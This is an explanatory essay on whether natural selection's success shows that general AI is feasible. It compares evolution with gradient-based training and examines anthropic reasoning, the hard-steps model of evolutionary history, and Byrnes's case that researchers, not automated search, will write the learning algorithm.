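# Evolution as evidence about AI: could a search like natural selection find general intelligence with limited data?

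## Natural selection and AI training as two-level searches

Human intelligence is the one undisputed example of general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across a wide range of tasks, including tasks that no ancestor ever faced. Natural selection produced it through a slow search over genomes, without a designer or foresight. People who work on AI have long used that history to judge how hard it will be to build a machine with general intelligence, but they have drawn opposite lessons from it. Much of the disagreement comes from whether they compare evolution to the training of a neural network, to the work of the researchers who design it, or to something in between.

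### Search with and without directions

Natural selection acts on any population whose members copy themselves, vary, and leave more or fewer copies because of that variation. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* uses companies to show why faithful copying matters. Firms differ, and bankruptcy removes the worse ones, but a good firm cannot clone itself as a bacterium can, so today's firms are not the extremely efficient descendants of one excellent firm. Genomes are copied faithfully, with occasional errors, and over many generations the variants that help reproduction become more common.

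The search is slow because each test returns little information. An organism's number of offspring reflects the combined effects of its eyesight, immune system, judgement and luck, and doesn't show which gene was responsible. Gwern compares this to running a business in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, which gives one bit of information about millions or billions of decisions. The only way to learn from such feedback is to run many businesses and let the better decisions accumulate among the survivors.

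Gradient descent, the method that trains modern neural networks, gets far more information from each test than natural selection does. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a "loss" measures how wrong its output is. Because every step from the parameters to the loss is differentiable, a procedure called backpropagation can work backwards through the calculation and find how a small change in each parameter alone would affect the loss. These values make up the gradient. Training moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025) contrasts such methods with "zeroth-order" search, which only tries things and scores the results. Zeroth-order search works even when derivatives can't be computed,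 but it needs more trials and converges more slowly, especially when there are many parameters.

Natural selection is a zeroth-order search in this sense, and so are evolution strategies, a family of computer methods modelled on it. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes them as methods that use only the fitness score of each candidate, which is a list of parameters called a "genotype".

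Hübotter, Thill and colleagues (2026), in *An Educated Guess*, calculate how many trials a blind search needs to estimate a gradient in the simplest case. Each trial nudges all m parameters of a network at once by small random amounts and measures the change in the loss. This gives a single number, the slope of the loss along one random direction. Averaging the directions from n trials, each weighted by the change it produced, gives an estimate of the gradient. If the nudges follow a bell curve, the expected squared error of the estimate, relative to the squared length of the true gradient, is (m + 1)/n, ignoring a small error from the size of the nudges. A network with a million parameters therefore needs about a million trials before the error shrinks to the size of the gradient itself, and about a hundred million before the squared error falls to 1 per cent of the gradient's squared length.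 Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

That ratio does not apply directly to biology, because a search can make progress on a poor estimate of the gradient, selection tests a whole population in parallel, and sexual reproduction recombines variants that arose in different lineages. Even between computer programs, the gap can be much smaller than the formula suggests. Gwern describes a 2017 experiment in which Salimans and colleagues had thousands of slightly randomised networks play Atari video games and built each new network from the scores of the old ones. Methods that used backpropagation needed 3 to 10 times fewer samples, with a larger advantage on harder games, even though these networks had vastly more than ten parameters. The gap was probably this small partly because the backpropagation methods also had little information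 to learn from. In their simplest form, they treat every move in a won game as good and every move in a lost game as bad.

### The outer search and the inner algorithm

Natural selection and AI training are both searches that can produce an algorithm. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), illustrates this with a program that learns to play PacMan through reinforcement learning. An inner algorithm takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs moves. An outer search, usually some form of gradient descent, uses the game's scores to edit the inner algorithm so that it tends to play better. In biology, the inner algorithm runs in a brain, taking in sensations and outputting muscle commands, and the outer search is natural selection, which edits the inner algorithm through the genome.

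A brain keeps learning for as long as its owner lives, whereas the PacMan player need not learn anything more once training ends; it just turns pixels into moves. The genome specifies much of how a brain learns, and experience then fills in most of what an adult knows, so biology has a learning process inside a search process. The inner process also runs far faster. By Quintin Pope's rough count in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while selection takes a single step.

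Gwern's essay explains why such an arrangement might work well. The outer search is slow and wasteful, but it selects on the real outcome, which is whether a lineage continues or dies out. The inner algorithm is fast and efficient because it optimizes proxies for that outcome, such as relief from pain. A proxy can lead to behavior that harms the lineage, in which case the outer search eventually eliminates the inner algorithm that relied on it.

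Researchers at the AI company DeepMind built a system of this kind in 2018 for a capture-the-flag video game. The result of a match provides perhaps one bit of information, far too little to train networks with millions of parameters at a reasonable speed. Each agent therefore learned during matches from richer internal rewards, based on the points the game awards. But an agent that learns this way can score many points and still lose, for instance by neglecting its team-mates. The researchers therefore added an outer search over a population of 30 agents, which replaced agents that performed badly with mutated copies of better ones. These mutations changed the agents' internal rewards.

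An artificial inner algorithm can also learn. Gwern's example is a network with a short-term memory in a T-shaped maze, where the reward is in the left or right arm and occasionally switches sides. If training presents the trials one at a time and out of order, the network can do no better than guess or always turn the same way. If training presents them in sequence, gradient descent can produce a network that counts its recent failures and changes arms after a few. Its parameters stay fixed while it does this, so the learning takes place entirely in its memory. Meta-learning is the general technique of using one learning process to improve another. Large language models do something similar, called in-context learning, when they pick up a pattern from examples in their input.

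### Sample efficiency and out-of-distribution generalisation

Sample efficiency is how well a system performs for a given amount of data or experience. In a standard toy problem, a program must balance a pole on a moving cart. Gwern reports that PILCO, a program that builds a model of the cart and plans with it, can solve the problem in as few as 10 attempts, while common reinforcement-learning methods can struggle to do so in 10,000. But PILCO needs so much computation that nobody can run it on problems much more complex than the cart. A search can be efficient with data without being efficient with computing time, and vice versa.

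How much data a person learns from depends on where the count starts. Dwarkesh Patel observes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even after adding the teenager's roughly sixteen years of experience with moving objects, he finds the total at least a thousand times smaller than what the makers of self-driving cars have needed. People disagree about whether to count the experience of the teenager's ancestors as well.

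Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on tasks or inputs unlike those on which a system was trained or selected. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave Patel an example in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). The early language model GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of literary text, mostly fan fiction as Amodei remembers it, and getting better at predicting that text did not help it much with other kinds. Its successor, GPT-2, was trained on a broad range of web text and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices that it had not seen before, such a model could roughly continue the pattern. But broad training also leaves fewer inputs unfamiliar, so it may be hard to tell how much of the improvement is generalisation.

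It also matters which of the two levels we are testing. Selection shaped the human genome in a world without calculus, so when a person learns calculus, the genome has succeeded on a new task. But that person's brain developed among schools and textbooks, so calculus was part of its training. Pope stresses this distinction between giving a trained system new inputs and training a fresh copy on them.

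### Three ways to match biology to AI

Biology has natural selection and learning within a lifetime. AI has researchers who write learning algorithms, a long first stage of training called pretraining (in a language model, learning to predict text), later training stages, and whatever the finished model learns in use. People pair the AI processes with the biological ones in different ways, and each pairing calls for a different comparison of data.

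| Mapping | What corresponds to evolution | What corresponds to within-lifetime learning | Which data to compare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining as evolution | Pretraining | What the model learns afterwards, in later training or in context | Pretraining text with the experience of all the ancestors that selection tested; one person's experience with what a pretrained model needs to learn something new |
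| Researchers as evolution | The people who design the learning algorithm | The whole of training | Training data with one person's experience since birth; evolution's trials with researchers' experiments |
| Training as both | Part of training | The rest of training | All training data with evolution's data and one lifetime's data added together |

Patel's essay estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion gets 50,000 times as many tokens as that person, and one trained on 100 trillion gets 500,000 times as many.

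If researchers correspond to evolution, that ratio counts fully against today's learning algorithms. Byrnes takes this view in the "genome = code" analogy, where the genome is the program that engineers write and childhood is the training run. Patel leans the same way because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, too little to store the strengths of a brain's connections. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for a learner, and that the equivalent of training happens after birth. Counting sights and sounds shrinks the ratio, since by his estimate they raise a person's intake to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. He replies that people born blind or deaf develop the same general intelligence from much less data.

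Andrej Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI, loosely matches pretraining to evolution. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he told Patel that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, so a great deal must be built in, and that pretraining is a "crappy evolution" which gives a network a comparable starting point. On this view, the ratio of 50,000 or more compares a childhood with the model's counterpart to evolution, so it doesn't measure how well a finished model learns. Patel objected that evolution supplies a way of finding knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that the genome must encode learning algorithms, but said that pretraining supplies both knowledge and a way of learning, because a network that learns to predict the internet also acquires procedures for learning in context.

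This mapping at least suggests a fairer test, which is to measure how much data a pretrained model needs to learn one more skill. Patel thinks models do badly on this test, because an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, while AI companies buy practice material from at least hundreds of experts for each skill. Amodei points instead to how well models adapt to material in their context. Both could be right, because they are describing different kinds of learning after pretraining.

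Amodei's proposal to Patel comes closest to treating training as both evolution and a child's learning. A language model starts from random parameters, while a newborn's brain starts with its regions already wired to particular inputs and outputs, so training has to produce some of what evolution gave the child as well as what the child learns. He places pretraining somewhere between the two processes. This is plausible, but nobody can express what selection contributed as a number of tokens, so the comparison has no figure for the human side.

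### Two questions about limited data

Knowing how much data evolution needed to find general intelligence would not settle whether a similar search could find it with the data and computing time that people have. Selection may have received very little information, a count of offspring per organism, and still have used an enormous amount of computation, because each count required a whole life in which a nervous system controlled a body. Engineers who wanted to repeat the process would have to reproduce those lives or simulate them. But evolution may also have wasted most of its trials, in which case a search that follows gradients might need only a small fraction of them.

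There are three positions on these questions. The first is that general intelligence must be fairly easy to find, since a search as crude as natural selection found it. The second is that blind search on evolution's scale would take more resources than people will ever have, so general intelligence will come from researchers who work out how learning should operate and write the algorithm themselves. The third is that large-scale training already plays the role of evolution, and that it needs so much data because it has to build from nothing what a human infant inherits.

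## The case that evolution's success shows AI is feasible

The view that general intelligence must be fairly easy to find predates modern machine learning. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1976 that nature's several examples of intelligence should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared AI to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown was possible long before people built an aeroplane. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) quote him as a defender of what they call the evolutionary argument for AI, and then examine it critically.

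They also quote a version by the philosopher David Chalmers, which has two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, without a miracle. The second is that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI too, and before long. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers was asking what happens once machines become more intelligent than people, and the argument gave him a reason to expect such machines. Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the first premise. The second requires an inference from what evolution did to what engineers can do, and how soon.

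### From "possible" to "not very hard"

The comparison with flight can support two conclusions, one much stronger than the other. The weaker one is that AI is possible. This follows from the fact that a physical process produced a thinking brain, plus the assumption that a machine can reproduce whatever makes a brain intelligent. It doesn't matter how unlikely intelligence was to evolve, because even if it had evolved on only one planet in the universe, that planet would still hold billions of working examples. Someone could reject the assumption, for instance by holding that brains depend on physics that no computer can reproduce, but the odds of intelligence evolving don't affect that objection.

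The stronger conclusion is that AI is not very hard and will arrive fairly soon. Birds flew over people's heads for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, so a working example is weak evidence about dates. Shulman and Bostrom set out what else the stronger conclusion needs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was not hard for evolution.
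3. If it was not hard for evolution, then building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

A search can succeed because good solutions are common or because it got lucky, and "hard" here refers to the second case. In the non-hard case, many simple algorithms for intelligence exist, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent inhabitants. In the hard case, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so evolution needs extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with a world in which only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life produces intelligence.

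They grant the first and fourth premises. The usual argument for the third is that engineers have foresight and better ways to search. Much of natural selection's power goes to matters unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck on a tolerable design when every small change makes things worse. Engineers can avoid much of this, for example by giving their candidates steadily harder intelligence tests. Gradient descent adds to the advantage because it uses richer feedback.

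Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. On this view, evolution's success puts an upper bound on a problem's difficulty, and the difficulty for people should be well below it. But one could as easily list things that evolution does much better than engineers, such as building a body that repairs itself. Shulman allows that people's speed advantage over evolution may vary from problem to problem, and that evolution had far more time and far larger populations to work with. The third premise therefore needs its own evidence about what AI researchers can do.

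A second version of the argument tries to avoid relying on the cleverness of researchers. Like the first version, it needs the second premise, but it replaces the third and fourth with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat evolution's search, so that blind trial and error would produce intelligence again. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that computers will be fast enough, because they estimate that even a century of steady hardware improvement would not supply enough computation unless a smarter search enormously reduced the amount needed.

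### What we can infer from our own existence

That premise sounds like common sense, but Shulman's slides explain why the inference behind it is sensible for sonar and suspect for intelligence. The inference is that because sonar, flight, photosynthesis and human-level intelligence all evolved on Earth, each seems to be something that four billion years of evolution will produce on a typical living planet. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to find ourselves on a planet without it. But even if intelligence were extremely hard to evolve, anyone able to consider the question would live on a planet where it had evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can look back only on the histories of places that produced observers.

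How much we can infer from our existence about the odds of intelligence evolving depends on an unsettled question in probability theory. Shulman and Bostrom work through the two leading answers. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings". The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. Applying both means multiplying the ordinary probability of each possible world by the number of observers there who could be you for all you can tell, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

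One of their thought experiments shows the difference. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. Under self-sampling, a person who hasn't yet seen their room number should consider heads and tails equally likely, because everyone in either world is in that position. If the number is between one and ten, the odds become 100 to 1 for heads, since everyone in the heads world has such a number but only 1 per cent of people in the tails world do. Under self-indication, the person should start out favouring tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates a hundred times as many people, and seeing a low room number brings the odds back to even.

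Consider two hypotheses about how often intelligence evolves. On Easy, it evolves on one suitable planet in ten, and on Hard, on one in a trillion. Suppose that we consider them equally likely before taking our own existence into account, that the universe has 10<sup>22</sup> suitable planets (a number chosen only for the arithmetic), and that all civilisations have similar populations.

| | Easy (1 in 10) | Hard (1 in a trillion) |
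| --- | --- | --- |
| Planets with civilisations | 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Probability before we consider our existence | 50% | 50% |
| Probability afterwards, under self-sampling | 50% | 50% |
| Probability afterwards, under self-indication | almost 100% | about 1 in 100 billion |

Self-sampling leaves the odds unchanged, because every observer on either hypothesis comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Self-indication multiplies the odds of Easy by 100 billion, because Easy has 100 billion times as many civilisations. If fossils and genes then favoured Hard by a million to one, someone who accepted self-indication should still favour Easy by 100,000 to one, whereas someone who relied on self-sampling alone should favour Hard by a million to one. But even self-sampling would favour Easy if the universe had only a thousand suitable planets, because it would then be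 very unlikely under Hard that anyone existed.

We could quickly defend the second premise by accepting self-indication. But under self-indication, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Many people will doubt any rule that lets them settle a question about astronomy without astronomical evidence. Self-sampling has a problem too, because its results can depend on which beings we count in the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose them.

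Self-indication also doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence arose quickly and reliably, few civilisations would appear as late in their planet's life as ours did, and some older civilisation might have reached Earth first. And if advanced civilisations can simulate vast numbers of people with experiences like ours, a few civilisations in a galaxy might produce nearly as many such people as one in every planetary system would. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that self-indication is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per planetary system, but not with anything close to one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>.

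### Hard steps and the timing of evolution

People who don't use the self-indication assumption have to look for evidence in the details of Earth's history. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter found such evidence in the timing of our arrival. Intelligence took about four billion years to evolve, and the brightening Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion. The pace of evolution and the lifetime of a star depend on quite different processes, so it is odd that the two timescales are so close.

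Carter considered the average time that intelligence would take to evolve if a planet stayed habitable indefinitely. Before looking at the evidence, we don't know even the order of magnitude of this time, so it is unlikely to be close to Earth's habitable lifetime. If it were much shorter, we should have evolved early in that lifetime, but we didn't. It is therefore probably much longer, in which case most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. On the few where it does evolve, it will often appear fairly close to the end of the planet's habitable lifetime.

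To explain the delay, Carter proposed that evolution must pass through one or more hard steps. His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with an example about locks, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. A person must pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear only from people who open all five within an hour. In one successful run, the times from shortest to longest were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easiest locks are still recognisable, but it is impossible to tell which of the other three usually takes a hundred hours. If one of those three were replaced with a lock that takes a million years on average, it would still open in about a quarter of an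 hour in the successful runs.

The mathematics is simple if every step is very unlikely to happen within the available time. Each step is then about equally likely to occur at any moment once the step before it has happened. If we look only at planets where all *n* steps did happen, their dates are spread like *n* points dropped at random on a line and read from left to right. On average the points cut the line into *n* + 1 equal pieces. As Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, writes it, the expected date of step *m* is

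*m* × *t*<sub>h</sub> / (*n* + 1),

where *t*<sub>h</sub> is the time for which the planet stays habitable. Hard steps should therefore be roughly evenly spaced, and the time left after the last one should be about as long as the gaps between them.

This allows a rough estimate of the number of hard steps. The best fit is four if about a fifth of Earth's habitable time remains. Carter originally proposed one or two because he assumed that Earth would stay habitable for the Sun's full ten billion years, and he raised his estimate to five or six when climate models shortened that window. The estimate is imprecise because the chance of completing all *n* steps in the first four-fifths of the window is 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 21 per cent for seven steps, as Hanson found, and about 1 per cent for twenty. Earth's history is very unlikely to include hundreds of hard steps, but it could include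 several, and their dates would look the same whether each usually takes twenty billion years or twenty trillion.

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead fixed the number of transitions and used their dates to estimate how long each one usually takes. In their main four-step version, the transitions are the origin of life (about 3.8 billion years ago), of eukaryotes, or cells with a nucleus (1.8 billion), of sexual reproduction (1.2 billion) and of human intelligence (roughly now). Their prior for each transition's typical time gave equal weight to every order of magnitude between 10<sup>-14</sup> and 10<sup>10</sup> billion years. They then updated on the dates, correcting for our only being able to observe a history in which all four transitions happened in time.

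Before the update, they gave an 18 per cent probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 per cent chance of completing all four transitions. Afterwards they gave 0.03 per cent. They now gave about 89 per cent probability that the chance is below one in 10<sup>24</sup>, which would probably mean we are alone in the observable universe.

These figures depend heavily on the prior. The dates rule out transitions that usually happen very fast, but they fit a typical waiting time of a hundred billion years about as well as one of a billion billion. The estimated chance of intelligence therefore falls as the prior allows longer waiting times. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have had to cap each typical waiting time at about ten billion years for half of the posterior probability to fall on rates with a better than 1 per cent chance of success. They consider such a cap unreasonable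 because so little is known about these transitions, but they concede that their own upper limit is arbitrary. Adopting the self-indication assumption would overturn their result.

A different objection is that the hard steps may never have been hard. The main reason for calling a transition improbable is that it seems to have happened only once. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) point out in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that evidence of other occurrences may have been lost. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures from bacteria some 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestors of algae and plants had done so. Only three such species are known today. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed them, and the first acquisition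 would look unique.

The first organisms to evolve a trait can also prevent it from evolving again. Once they fill a niche, a newcomer with a less refined version of the same trait has little chance of competing. Life may also have prevented its own second origin, since photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and so destroyed the conditions in which life first arose.

Mills and colleagues explain the late arrival of humans without appealing to luck. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago. Human life was therefore impossible for the first 91 per cent of Earth's history, however easily intelligence evolves. This is a good reason for the kind of long delay that Carter had said was hard to explain.

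Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which the last two transitions had to wait for oxygen and for vertebrates on land. This raised the odds of intelligence, but more than 60 per cent of the probability still fell on rates that gave intelligence less than a one in a trillion chance of evolving. Mills and colleagues show that the dates have another reasonable explanation, but don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their argument removes a reason to believe that intelligence is rare, but doesn't show that it is common.

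In his reply, Watson accepts some of the criticism but keeps the model. He adds periods during which the next step cannot happen because the planet is still changing, such as the long wait between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and an atmosphere rich in oxygen. If these delays add up to Δ, the expected date of the last step becomes (*n* × *t*<sub>h</sub> + Δ) / (*n* + 1). With 1.5 billion years of delays, the best fit drops from four hard steps to two or three. Watson suggests that the hard steps were oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the origin of eukaryotes and, last, the emergence of humans.

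### Which hard steps would matter to engineers

A hard step anywhere in the evolution of intelligence makes intelligent life on other planets less likely, but its relevance to AI depends largely on where it occurred. Suppose that the origin of life needed a one-in-a-trillion accident and that everything afterwards was easy. Intelligent life would then be extremely rare, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude, and the second premise, read literally, would be false. But engineers already have computers and electric power and don't have to create a living cell, so luck in the origin of cells or photosynthesis would have almost no bearing on whether they can build AI.

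A hard step between apes and humans, however, could make AI harder to build. Apes already have large brains, hands and long childhoods, so if almost no planet with apes ever produces anything like a human, whatever turns an ape's abilities into general intelligence must be very hard for a blind search to find. AI researchers would have to find the same thing or copy it from the brain. Without such a step, human-level AI might follow soon after chimpanzee-level AI. Shulman's slides mention the possibility that we would then get little warning.

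The timing model limits how many hard steps could have occurred since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees parted about six million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there has been at most one, because hard steps should be far apart. If five hard steps fell at random over 5.5 billion years, the chance that the last two were within six million years of each other would be about 0.5 per cent. The model is still compatible with one hard step in the growth of the human brain.

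Watson thinks the step to a species capable of technology was probably hard. He sees no basic reason why such a species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, yet only one did. Mills and colleagues had already offered a reply to this argument. They note that most of the abilities behind human technology, including tool use and the passing on of learned behaviour, also exist in other animals to a lesser degree. Several lines of early humans or other primates may have developed something like our intelligence, and our own ancestors may then have driven the rest to extinction. That would make us look unique even if the step was easy. We can't use the probabilities that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated to decide between these views, because their four-step model counts everything from the first sexual reproduction to the present as the evolution of intelligence,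 including the origin of animals and of brains.

Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved considerable intelligence separately, which counts against a hard step between the earliest nervous systems and brains like theirs. But they all inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor. Shulman raises the possibility that this ancestor, by great luck, had a type of nervous system that works well when it gets bigger. That hard step would have come early, but engineers would still need a design with the same property, though they would have plenty of simple animals to study.

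### How far the argument survives

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument but don't defeat it. Self-indication strongly supports the second premise. Self-sampling gives a mixed result, perhaps with moderate support, because the evolutionary record rules out many of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. For example, human intelligence can't have needed a long series of lucky accidents in the recent past. The main possibilities left are that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve once there are nervous systems, that the first nervous systems were unusually good, or that a single hard step separates us from other clever animals. The dates give little reason to change one's mind if one already thought the last of these likely.

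The same considerations affect any attempt to use evolution's total computation as an upper bound on what AI will need. Such an estimate assumes that one run of evolution is enough. If intelligence arises on only one planet in a trillion, repeating evolution until it succeeded would take about a trillion times as much computation on average, and the bound would be useless in practice. A search that begins with simulated nerve cells needs a smaller correction, because only the luck involved after nerve cells evolved should count. On the present evidence, it could need no correction at all, or an enormous one if there was a hard step between apes and humans.

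None of this supports the third premise, that engineers can do without extreme difficulty what evolution did without extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom leave its truth outside the scope of their paper, but warn that the premise can easily make the whole argument pointless. Someone confident enough that researchers will find clever new methods should expect researchers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution, and so doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

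## The case that people will design the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes trained as a physicist and now studies brain algorithms and AI safety. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he predicts that people will invent the learning algorithm behind AGI, much as they invented the aeroplane, and that automated search will at most help them adjust it. Much of his argument is that a learning algorithm may have to run for a long time before anyone can tell how good it is, so an automated search could test very few of them.

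### Three ingredients and a different analogy

Byrnes's target is narrower than his title suggests. He objects to a picture of AI development that has all three of these ingredients:

1. People write and run an outer search, such as gradient descent, which finds an inner algorithm.
2. The outer search is the lead designer. The inner algorithm might plan by exploring a tree of possible moves, for instance, while the programmers who look at it have no idea that it does so.
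3. The inner algorithm is the finished AI. It can answer a hard question without any help from the outer search, just as a person can answer one without first raising several generations of descendants.

He expects AGI to involve only two of them. Without the second, an outer search only adjusts a few settings, such as the number of layers, in a program that people wrote and understand. Byrnes thinks this will quite plausibly be part of AI development. Without the third, the outer algorithm keeps running while the AI works. He thinks this is likely because he sees human learning the same way, with the brain's innate learning rules editing what a person knows throughout life.

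His own "genome = code" analogy leaves natural selection out:

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
| --- | --- |
| The genome | The source code for building and training the system |
| Learning within a lifetime | The training run |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the trained system behaves |

Engineers write the code, so they take the place of evolution. One reader suggested adding a top row that pairs genomes competing over millions of generations with code libraries competing over thousands of days. That would make the research community an outer search, but an unusual one, because researchers usually have reason to expect a change to help before they try it.

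Byrnes divides the brain into a subsystem that learns a model of the world and acts on it, and another that calculates rewards. He expects engineers to work out something like the learning subsystem and then supply their own reward function, rather than an automated search to find both at once, tangled together in a program nobody understands.

### Simple to write, expensive to run

Byrnes first appeals to precedent. Engineers who wanted to fly studied wings and aerodynamics and tested their ideas, rather than running many generations of automated search over simulated animals. People who build robots or try to imitate photosynthesis also work this way, and every well-known learning algorithm had a human inventor. A reader objected that AI is unlike these fields because it already depends on training runs, which are enormous automated searches. Byrnes conceded that precedents "only go so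 far".

Byrnes's better argument is that automated design works best for algorithms that take little computation to run and are extremely complicated. He thinks this is why someone might happily let gradient descent design an image classifier but not a learning algorithm. An image classifier can process thousands of pictures a second, so a search can test it millions of times, and it has to capture details, such as the shapes and colours of trucks, that nobody could write down by hand. A learning algorithm may run for weeks on a supercomputer, and it works by a few general principles, such as that things seen before will probably appear again, that objects are made of other objects, and that related things tend to be close together in space and time.

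"Simple" here means simple compared with what the algorithm learns. Byrnes's example of a modern learning algorithm is the one behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft. That algorithm combined at least half a dozen techniques, and people wrote all of it except perhaps the values of some settings.

Like Patel, Byrnes argues that the genome is too small to hold what an adult knows, because it stores less than a gigabyte while the cortex has over 100 trillion connections. (Patel's figure of three gigabytes comes from storing each of the genome's three billion letters as a full byte, when two bits are enough.) Byrnes later accepted a correction that the number of connections doesn't measure stored information, since a perfectly regular grid of connections would store nothing, but he thinks the conclusion still holds. The genome's size is good evidence that it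 doesn't contain much knowledge, but weaker evidence that the learning algorithm is simple enough to invent, because a gigabyte is still far more code than any engineer could write. Byrnes suggests that specifying how the regions of the cortex connect would take hundreds or low thousands of bits, but says he is just guessing.

In 2021, Byrnes addressed the objection that someone would already have found the algorithm if it were so simple. He replied that nobody had GPT-3 in 2015 either, because nobody had yet invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He explained why evolution took billions of years by arguing that a good learning algorithm achieves little without a large enough brain, suitable rewards and a culture full of ideas. Early humans had no reason to share ideas until others listened, or to listen until others shared them. So evolution's long delay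 needn't be evidence against a simple algorithm, though it isn't evidence for one.

Byrnes returned to the question in 2025 in *Foom & Doom 1*, where he discusses the old scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. He considers the objection that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it already. He concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier, but he offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases.

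### Sorting by matrix multiplication

Even if an automated search found the right learning algorithm, Byrnes expects that its version would run much more slowly than one written by people. A computer carries out nearly the same low-level operations for any network of a given design, whatever the network has learned. For most networks, these are largely matrix multiplications. If the learning algorithm needs to sort a list and the programmers didn't foresee this, the search has to build a sorting method out of matrix multiplications.

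A rough calculation shows how wasteful that can be. An ordinary program sorts a thousand numbers with about 10,000 comparisons. Putting them in order by multiplying them by a matrix takes a million multiplications, even if the correct order is already known. With a million numbers, the matrix method needs about 50,000 times as many operations as the ordinary program. Computers do matrix multiplication very fast, which makes up for some of the difference but not all.

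Byrnes thinks the penalty for a whole learning algorithm could be many orders of magnitude, because he expects AGI to need several components that do different kinds of calculation, as he believes the brain does. Engineers who know that a component needs to store and look up records can use the computer's memory directly, rather than rely on whatever imitation of memory the search has found.

A reader replied that the slowdown should be far less than tenfold for almost any algorithm that people care about. The reader argued that researchers can pick a network design that suits the fastest hardware, and training will then find ways to use the operations that the hardware does well. Byrnes answered that he found it hard to imagine an older kind of network inventing tree search except by a hopelessly roundabout route. If researchers fix this by designing better networks, he said, people are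 improving the learning algorithm, as he predicted. Neither had measurements, and Byrnes agreed that someone could investigate the size of the slowdown in more detail. His argument is strongest for operations that nobody anticipated, but researchers can anticipate more operations as they learn what their networks need.

### When every trial starts from nothing

Byrnes divides the possible routes to AGI into five cases, according to how the system comes to understand the world. He defines understanding as a web of concepts that keeps growing as new ideas build on old ones.

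In Case 1, the inner algorithm can build this web only while the outer algorithm keeps editing it. If an AI works on a question for ten minutes, and what it permanently learns in the first five is essential to what it does in the last five, there is no real boundary between training and use. Byrnes puts human learning in this case, and it's the one he finds very plausible for AGI. Case 1 lacks the third ingredient, so it doesn't fit the evolution analogy.

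Case 2 most resembles natural selection. The outer search starts an inner algorithm with no knowledge, lets it learn until it reaches general intelligence, scores it, edits it and starts again from nothing. Because a human brain takes years to acquire common sense, Byrnes thinks each trial of an early, barely working AGI would last at least weeks or months, and he wouldn't be surprised if one took more than a year.

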